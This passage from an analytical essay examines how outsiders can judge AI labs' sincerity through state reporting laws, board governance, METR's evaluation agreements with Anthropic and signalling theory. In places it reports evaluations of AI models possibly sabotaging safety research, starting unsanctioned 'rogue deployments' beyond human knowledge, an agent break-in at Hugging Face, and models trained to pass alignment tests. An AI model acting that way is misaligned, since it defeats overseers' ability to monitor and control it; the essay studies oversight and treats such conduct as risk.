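SB 53 exempts the quarterly summaries from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get them with an ordinary records request. SB 53 also lets a lab submit them on another reasonable schedule if it tells the state. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies in detail what labs must disclose about internal deployments. A California official could therefore receive a summary every quarter without learning how many unreleased models a lab has.

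SB 53 requires a lab to publish a separate report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to others, so keeping a model for internal use does not trigger this duty. The voluntary European code has a similar gap, because a lab that signs it submits a report on a model when putting it on the European market. An internal model might appear only later, in the report on a product the lab used it to help build.

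Labs also have to report serious incidents. SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code gives them two to 15 days, depending on severity. From 2027 California will publish an annual report on these incidents, in anonymised and combined form. Readers will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not which lab had them.

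The public benefits indirectly from labs' confidential reports to the state. A lab that understates its risks in them may be breaking the law, and officials can compare the reports with what the lab publishes. But this protection depends on officials having the time and expertise to make the comparison, which outsiders have little way to check.

### Board decisions

Outsiders can usually find out who sits on a lab's board, who appointed the directors and what powers the charter gives them. They can't normally see how directors voted, what staff advised or which warnings the board rejected.

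OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The decision was unusually visible, but outsiders could not see the evidence behind it. If the directors had considered the same evidence and kept him, the public might never have known that his job was in question. Outsiders have less information about Google DeepMind, because Alphabet's filings are about the parent company's board.

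A stock-market listing gives outsiders a little information about board decisions. A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must announce a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned because of a disagreement over how the company operates, it must describe the disagreement. It must also report how often the board met and which directors missed more than a quarter of their meetings. But if a director loses an argument about safety and stays on the board, the company need not disclose the argument. Shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic is, can ask to inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose. They can go to court if the company refuses, though few members of the public could pursue such a case.

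Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. The trustees may have discussed a review and decided against it, which would be a judgement outsiders could disagree with. Or they may never have considered one, which would suggest that the Trust was not paying enough attention.

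### Whether stockholders can overrule the Trust

In 2024 Stein-Perlman asked whether Anthropic's stockholders could overrule the Trust. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not published how large that majority must be. If investors could easily assemble one, the trustees might lose their power as soon as they used it to slow the company down.

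The certificate of incorporation left open whether stockholders can overrule the Trust. If Mowshowitz read the later prospectus correctly, the founders and employees can do so by acting together. This does not establish whether outside investors could overrule the Trust against the founders' wishes, which would be more worrying for anyone who trusts the founders more than the investors.

Outsiders can't tell from the filings how this power affects the trustees. Trustees who expected to be overruled might avoid appointing a director who would vote for a long pause, and the founders and employees would then never need to hold a vote.

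## Using outside evaluators to see inside a lab

People who can't see a lab's internal records can sometimes learn about them from an outside evaluator. The evaluator examines non-public evidence under an agreement with the lab, forms a judgement and publishes as much as the agreement allows. This gives the public information about conditions that can't be checked without access to the lab, though the public usually gets the evaluator's conclusion without most of the evidence.

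METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Three METR staff read the private version and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (Akinai, 2026), an article in a Japanese online newspaper, the private version contained examples of worrying behaviour by the models and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier.

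A reader of the review learns this without seeing any of the examples. But the reader has to trust that Anthropic gave METR an honest document, and that METR understood it and reported anything worse that it found. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the lab wrote the only document the evaluator saw, or could have blocked an unfavourable one. Both were true here, so outsiders need to know the terms an evaluator worked under as well as its conclusions.

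### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit can give. By an audit they mean rigorous checking of a lab's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. They want audits to cover internal deployment, security and decision-making as well as the models that a lab sells. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

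- AAL-1 is the best that evaluators were already doing in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
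- AAL-3 would have the auditor take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter. It is not yet feasible either.

At the levels of auditing now feasible, a lab that hid a dangerous model well enough might still get a clean report. Brundage and colleagues also say that labs change their models and safeguards so often that a correct finding may mislead people within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when any assumption no longer holds.

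### How METR's terms have varied

METR has published more of this work on frontier labs than most evaluators, so its agreements are a good comparison. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models or groups of models since March 2023. METR produced twelve in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement.

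METR has also recently begun to examine how labs use their own models and reason about risk. The table compares the terms of five such engagements.

| Engagement | What METR could see | What the lab controlled | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, other internal documents, staff interviews | Redactions to its own report | Whether those redactions were justified |
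| Four-company pilot, February and March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Redactions about itself, and whether to withdraw silently | Which redactions METR thought highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Whether the review appeared at all, and redactions to any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
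| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redactions of any non-public information | Whether redactions occurred and mattered |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced 15 October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Removal of information in categories set in advance | What access METR really had |

The 2025 engagement concerned whether two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming assumptions that its argument depended on. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It couldn't publish the checklist answers, but Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the report's redactions. METR found them small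 and reasonable, and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred, so readers could tell that nothing was missing elsewhere.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant problems with Anthropic's report, but the published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. These fixes improved the report, but readers learned less about how well Anthropic reasons without outside review.

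For its next review, METR published both its original and its updated opinion. In the original, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and, in summarising it, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. A reader who looked only at the conclusion would have missed that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

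### The four-company pilot

For one month from mid-February 2026, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

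Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes while working on a task. No company had the right to approve the public report. But any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers know that four companies stayed, but can't tell whether another started and left. If labs are more likely to leave when the findings look bad, the labs in such a report will look safer than labs in general.

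METR disclosed other compromises. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant, so some interesting details were removed without notice. Because its work depends on good relations with the labs, it was slow to object to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report would have been little help to an outsider who wanted to know whether Anthropic was more careful than Meta, even though METR had seen inside both.

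One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true as long as participation is voluntary, and METR's admissions are good evidence for it.

A company's veto over a review can also affect what outsiders read, even if the company never uses it. Anthropic had a veto over the October 2026 review of its misalignment section, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about this review, but outsiders might never learn of a review that Anthropic had vetoed, and reviewers who know about a veto may soften their wording to avoid it.

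### The embedded team

In September 2026 Amodei called for every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's, and said that Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

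On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work. Anthropic would show the evaluators evidence it was unwilling to publish, and the evaluators would publish their reasoned conclusions.

Under the terms Akinai describes, six METR staff received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment. It excluded a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Its reasons for excluding the architecture were that evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and that it rarely matters for judging risk. Anthropic can still share it when it does matter. The six work separately from the rest of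 METR.

These terms would let METR notice failures that Anthropic had left out of its reports. A reviewer who reads only a risk report is unlikely to learn about an incident it omits, but someone who attends meetings and searches internal records might come across it.

Anthropic can't stop the embedded team from publishing. It can require that certain categories of information be removed, such as passages that reproduce its confidential intellectual property, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, and what access it had. If Anthropic used the categories to cut an embarrassing finding, outsiders would depend on METR to object publicly.

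### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what an evaluator can tell the public. METR tried to find out how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They took no payment but received free tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for the use of their models.

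The staff studied benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they got more access than they expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. They neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had really been 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

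Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks was distributed, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

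When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The benchmark results alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the pace had doubled. METR also relied on other evidence, some of which the public can't see.

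The cause was harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and the pace without it would have been 1.2.

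Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for computing power or yield nothing useful.

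Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. News reports gave these limits less space. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

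### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

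The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.2, and the difference mattered because a doubling is Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic might have chosen the wording to play down its speed, or because it was cautious about announcing a doubling it couldn't establish, so the episode is weak evidence about its motives. It is better evidence that outsiders should ask how close a model is to a threshold when Anthropic says the model has not reached it.

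Nobody could have worked this out from the public report alone. METR's access gave outsiders a number they could compare with what Anthropic had written, which is more useful than a general assurance that the report was fair.

Outsiders got much less of the evidence for METR's own conclusion. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that it had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its interpretation as well as its honesty. In METR's view, they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

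Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would harm Anthropic commercially and might help its rivals speed up. This is a serious reason for redacting, and both a sincerely safety-motivated lab and a purely commercial one would have it. But it could also justify hiding almost anything interesting about how a lab speeds up its research.

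Anthropic had a broader right to redact in this assessment than under the terms it had announced three weeks earlier for the embedded team, which allow redactions only in certain categories. If redactions remove as much of the evidence from the embedded team's reports, outsiders will know that the narrower terms made little difference.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei's pledge but before Anthropic published the terms.

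Gyges objects most strongly to the social ties between METR and the labs. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

Some of the ties are financial. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens, which Gyges points out are worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president.

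METR is also small, with about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, compared with thousands at Anthropic. And Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot deny its regulator access.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the suspicion that it protects its friends. In May it said that Anthropic had not supported one of Anthropic's main safety conclusions. In November it exposed the gap between "not yet" and 1.97, and its companion review that month found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published any of this.

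But in each of these reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It may have been right every time. Outsiders haven't seen what METR would do if it thought a valuable model was too dangerous to use, or how Anthropic would respond. A friendly evaluator can criticise the reasoning in a report without doing the company much harm, as long as it accepts the conclusion.

The size of the team is a weaker objection. Bank examiners and accountants look closely at only a sample of transactions, which works if the company can't predict or control what they choose. Six people with free access to internal tools may learn more than sixty who read documents the lab picked. They would still be too few to watch all of Anthropic's research, and the November assessment took nearly three months to study one issue.

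Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, since the company says it has embedded evaluators voluntarily. However, outsiders would probably notice if six evaluators whom Anthropic had announced left, whereas they could not tell if a company had quietly withdrawn from the pilot. Their departure would also damage Anthropic's reputation, which might deter it from ending the arrangement over a critical report, but perhaps not over a finding that would cost it a year's revenue.

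Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would answer some of these objections. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a lab to shop for a friendly auditor. A non-profit body with government-approved standards could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so evaluators helped write a standard that Gyges could use against them.

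Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It would like a pooled fund or a government to pay them, but neither option exists yet. Anthropic therefore pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run that project would still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

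### Judgement that outsiders can't check

Even a completely independent evaluator could be wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers should not have to accept an evaluator's opinion on hard scientific questions. Cotra does this kind of evaluation and helped write METR's report on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" labs' safety claims. The claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Labs report alignment scores, for example, but it is hard to tell whether they have simply trained their models to do well on the tests. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence, and publishing as much of it as they can,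 along with their methods. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could decide for themselves what the evidence meant.

Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends two months inside a lab and announces only that the lab's practices are adequate, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was careful, lazy, or friendly to the lab. With the evidence public, scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards, and labs could copy each other's methods, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons.

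Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything. METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality. They argue that many details should stay secret and need an expert to interpret them. They would give full audit reports to a company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary.

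The November assessment took the second approach, and Anthropic removed the kind of evidence that Cotra wants readers to have. Where a lab has good reason to keep evidence secret, a second evaluator could examine it independently. Two teams concluding that research had doubled in speed would be more convincing than one, even if neither could publish its data. Anthropic says it hopes eventually to have several evaluators with employee-like access, each publishing its own analysis.

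Some other evaluators have started with less access. Akinai reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review. A second evaluation adds less if both evaluators share funders and friends.

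### The White House Accord's pledge of outside auditors

Outside evaluation may soon spread beyond Anthropic. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Outsiders should be able to check whether a company that signed the pledge has named an auditor or evaluator. They will find it harder to learn what the auditors may see and publish. Akinai notes that the industry has no common standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report, so the terms vary by contract. One company could keep the pledge by using a team like METR's at Anthropic, and another by using a firm that reads a few policies and reports only to management.

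### Reading an evaluator's report

An outsider can compare such arrangements by checking each published report for the following information. If a report omits any of these points, it is safest to assume that the terms favoured the lab.

- Scope: which models, dates and risks the evaluator examined, and whether it investigated the lab or only reviewed a document that the lab had written. A finding about July's models may not hold for December's.
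- Access: who chose the evidence, which requests the lab refused, and whether the evaluator could test the models itself.
- Veto: whether the lab could have blocked the report or left the process without anyone announcing it. If it could, the reports that outsiders see may be a flattering selection.
- Redactions: who had the final say, and whether the evaluator could tell readers that a missing passage affected its conclusions.
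- Payment: who paid for the work, including in tokens or future contracts, and how much the evaluator would lose if the lab ended the relationship.
- Ties: whether the evaluators or their managers own shares in the lab, used to work there, live with or are close friends of its staff, or depend on the same funders. These ties matter most when the report is favourable and readers can't see the evidence.

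## Working out whether a costly act separates sincere labs from others

An evaluator working inside a lab can read its records but can't directly observe its leaders' motives. Outsiders have to infer whether a lab is sincere from what it says and does, and the lab knows this. Economists call this a signalling problem. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the theory, in which a sender knows something about itself that a receiver does not, and the receiver tries to infer it from the sender's behaviour. Here the lab is the sender, the outsider is the receiver, and the hidden fact, called the sender's type, is whether the lab is sincere.

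Sobel's examples include a doctor's framed degree and a phone message from an old friend. A doctor who faked a degree would face large penalties, so patients can reasonably assume hers is real, although it doesn't prove she is a good doctor. Leaving a message takes almost no effort, and the friend can say anything in it. Most of what labs say about their own motives is also easy to say, whether or not it is true.

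### When talk is informative

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true, such as an executive's assurance in an interview that safety comes first. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that such talk can be credible but does not generally lead to efficient results.

A receiver can learn more from what a sender says when their interests match more closely. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender who wants the receiver to be slightly wrong can't credibly report an exact figure, but can credibly report a range.

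Suppose a lab knows how risky its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. Outsiders think every value is equally likely, and the lab wants them to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. If it announced exact figures, outsiders would learn to add 10, the lab would then subtract more, and the figures would soon be meaningless. But the lab can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 70. Outsiders who hear "below" will guess 35, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" will guess 85. If the true risk is exactly 70, the lab wants them to guess 60, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to lie when the risk is higher or lower than 70. The lab could credibly use up to four ranges if it wanted outsiders to guess only 4 points too low, but they would learn nothing from its reports if it wanted them to guess 25 points too low.

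Outsiders can learn less from what a lab says about its sincerity than from what it says about risk, because a lab wants to be trusted whether or not it deserves trust. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who always wants the same response is a standard case in which cheap talk reveals nothing. Outsiders can therefore ask whether a lab would want them to believe a statement even if it were false. When a lab tells a software company about a security flaw in the company's product, both usually want the flaw fixed, so the company has good reason to take the report seriously. But even an insincere lab would want people to believe that it would give up profit for safety.

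Warnings between competitors are harder to classify. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, models two competing labs, each with private evidence of danger. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to gain an advantage, so even compelling evidence may not lead them to act together. A lab that shares only its most alarming findings can make this worse. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

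### The separating condition

Even when talk is uninformative, outsiders can learn whether a lab is sincere from an act that an insincere lab would lose more by doing than a sincere one. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines what employers can learn from an applicant's education.

In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, employers can't tell them apart, and education makes nobody more productive. An amount of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y* in money and effort, but costs a more productive worker half as much. Suppose employers require an amount *y*, and pay 2 to anyone who has it and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises a worker's wage by 1, so the more productive workers will meet it if *y*/2 is less than 1, and the less productive ones won't if *y* is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2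 therefore sorts the workers perfectly.

To apply this to labs, let B be what a lab gains if outsiders believe it is sincere. Let c_S be the net cost of some act to a sincere lab, and c_I the net cost to an insincere one. The net cost is what the lab gives up, minus anything it values about the act apart from its reputation. A lab will act if B covers its net cost, so only the sincere lab acts when:

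c_S ≤ B ≤ c_I

A costly act is a separating signal if outsiders' trust is worth more than the act costs a sincere lab (c_S) but less than it costs an insincere one (c_I). Suppose that delaying a release for extra tests would cost any lab 130 in lost sales, and that outsiders' trust is worth 100. A sincere lab also values the chance to prevent accidents at 70, so its net cost, c_S, is 60. An insincere lab doesn't care about the accidents, so c_I is 130. The sincere lab gains 40 by delaying, while the insincere lab would lose 30, so outsiders who see a delay can conclude that the lab is sincere.

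Whether an act separates the labs depends on the difference between their costs, not the size of those costs. If an act cost each lab 95, both would do it and outsiders would learn nothing, even though the act would cost the sincere lab more than delaying did. An act can also separate the labs at little cost to the sincere one. Allowing unannounced inspections, for example, might cost a lab 5 if it has kept its promises and 150 if it has secretly broken them.

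Outsiders who admire sacrifice may also demand more of it than they need to tell the labs apart. In Spence's example, an education requirement of 1.9 sorts the workers no better than a requirement of 1.1, but it costs the productive workers much more. If a six-week delay is already more than an insincere lab would accept, outsiders learn nothing more about sincerity from a twelve-week delay, and the sincere lab loses money it could have spent on safety research. The longer delay might still be worthwhile if it allows useful extra tests.

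### When trust becomes more valuable

If B rises from 100 to 150 and the costs stay the same, the sincere lab gains 90 by delaying and the insincere lab gains 20, so both delay. This is called pooling. Because both types send the same signal, an outsider who sees a delay should be exactly as confident as before that the lab is sincere. Labs can also pool by not delaying. If B fell to 50, neither type would delay, so the lack of a delay would not be evidence of insincerity.

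A reputation for safety can help a lab recruit researchers, win cautious customers and influence legislation. These benefits probably become more valuable as AI becomes more important. An act that only a sincere lab would have performed a few years ago may therefore be good business for any lab now, even if its cost hasn't changed. Spence similarly observed that if education pays too well relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and employers may learn nothing from it.

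He also showed that an uninformative signal can persist. If employers assume the worst of anyone without a certain qualification, every worker may get it, because the first to go without it would be worse off. A published safety framework may have become a signal of this kind for AI labs, since a lab without one would look reckless.

In Spence's model, employers find out how productive workers are after hiring them and can correct their beliefs. Outsiders rarely get such clear feedback about a lab's motives, so they could go on trusting a signal for years after insincere labs had started to copy it.

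### Acts that insincere labs sometimes copy

Few real acts separate labs perfectly, because some sincere labs won't perform a given act and some insincere ones will. An outsider can still learn from the act by using Bayes' rule, as Sobel's receivers do. The outsider multiplies the prior odds that the lab is sincere by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the act is if the lab is sincere than if it is not.

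Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a lab is sincere. If a sincere lab would perform the act with probability 0.8 and an insincere lab with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 2. Seeing the act moves the odds to 2 to 1, so the outsider should be 67% confident that the lab is sincere. If an insincere lab would perform it with probability 0.05, the ratio is 16 and the outsider should be 94% confident. An outsider who started at 20% would move to 33% in the first case and 80% in the second.

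A lab's failure to act is also evidence. With the first pair of probabilities, a sincere lab stays inactive 20% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, so an outsider who started out 50% confident that the lab was sincere should drop to 25%. But this holds only if the lab had an opportunity to act and outsiders would have noticed if it acted.

It is usually more useful to argue about how likely an insincere lab would be to take a costly action than about how likely a sincere lab would be to take it. People who defend a lab often argue about the sincere case, saying that its conduct is what a sincere lab would do. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere before it acts, and that a sincere lab would act with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.4. The act then raises the probability that the lab is sincere to 67%. Changing the 0.8 to 1 would increase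 that result only to 71%, while halving the 0.4 to 0.2 would increase it to 80%.

Outsiders can estimate how likely an insincere lab is to perform a costly act by looking at companies that don't claim to put safety first. If those companies do the same thing for legal or commercial reasons, an insincere lab probably would too. If they don't, the comparison is less reliable, because an insincere lab that has built its brand on safety has more to gain than those companies do from imitating a sincere lab.

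Outsiders can overcount the evidence when a lab's acts share a cause. Two independent acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would move someone from even odds to 80% confidence that the lab is sincere. But a lab that is about to sell shares might publish a safety plan and hire a well-known safety researcher for the same reason. If any lab that did one would also do the other, the second act adds no evidence, and the outsider should stay at 67%.

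### Four ways of paying

Much of the thinking about credible promises comes from international relations. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state's leaders can convince other states they are serious. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that would lose them support at home if they abandoned it. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops.

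*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Two of the four combinations are instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the cost of maintaining a foreign military base. Reducible costs fall due at once, but the sender can offset them by keeping its word. For example, a country that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense if it does go to war.

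*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applied the scheme to AI. It was written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, while Toner was on OpenAI's board. The table gives its examples for companies.

| Mechanism | When the lab pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Releasing information about a model's training data, performance and dangerous capabilities |
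| Sunk costs | At once | No | Investing in trusted hosting services and facilities for testing models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Committing to monitor incidents in real time |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can offset the cost by keeping its word | Publishing impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

Some of these examples fit more than one row. A lab that reveals how it trained a model helps its competitors immediately, which is a sunk cost. Only a promise to keep revealing its training methods ties its hands. Quek thinks most real signals are mixed in this way and recommends working out the effect of each part separately.

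To work out whether a signal separates sincere labs from insincere ones, outsiders need to ask why an insincere lab would lose more by sending it. Knowing which mechanism the lab has used doesn't settle this. When a lab ties its hands with a promise, the usual answer is that an insincere lab is more likely to break it. Suppose the penalty for breaking the promise is 200, and a sincere lab has a 5% chance of breaking it and an insincere lab a 60% chance. The expected penalties are 10 and 120, so if B is 100, only the sincere lab will make the promise. But if outsiders detect only 30% of breaches, the insincere lab's expected penalty falls to 36, and it makes the promise too. A promise about hidden conduct may therefore be close to cheap talk, even if the penalty looks severe.

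A sunk cost separates sincere labs from others only if sincere labs get more out of the spending than others do. Spending on testing facilities may not separate them, because a lab that cares only about sales also needs to know whether its models work. A large gift to charity would be even weaker evidence, unless sincere labs valued the charity's work more.

A lab may stop paying a cost that comes in instalments. Quek notes that such a signal may need something else to bind the sender, such as a contract to fund incident monitoring for five years. Holding back a finished model is also a continuing cost. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes one example, Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that delay is expensive because labs recoup much of a frontier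 model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Sincere and insincere labs both bear this cost, so a delay separates them only if the sincere lab values what it does with the time, or if the insincere lab has more sales to lose.

A less familiar kind of cost is a reducible one, which a lab pays up front and can recover by keeping its word. For example, a lab could deposit $5 billion with a trustee, who would return it after three years if independent evaluators found that the lab had kept a specified promise. A lab that expected to keep the promise would expect to lose only the use of the money for that time, while a lab that planned to break it would expect to lose the deposit.

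Quek also tested how people respond to the four mechanisms. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat of war, and set the cost of its signal at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the mechanisms, only the high-cost signal was more convincing than one with no cost. For the fourth, reducible costs, the low-cost signal was also more convincing. The experiments measured what people found credible, not whether they were right, and the participants were judging countries rather than companies. Still, if people respond to AI labs in the same way, they may underrate low-cost acts that separate labs well and overrate high-cost acts that any lab would perform.

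### When both labs tie their hands

A signal that reveals nothing about sincerity can still make a lab's behaviour more predictable. Suppose that breaking its promise would earn the lab $3 billion but cost it the $5 billion deposit. Even an insincere lab should then keep the promise. Sincere and insincere labs might both make the deposit, so outsiders could not use it to tell them apart, but they could rely on either to keep its promise.

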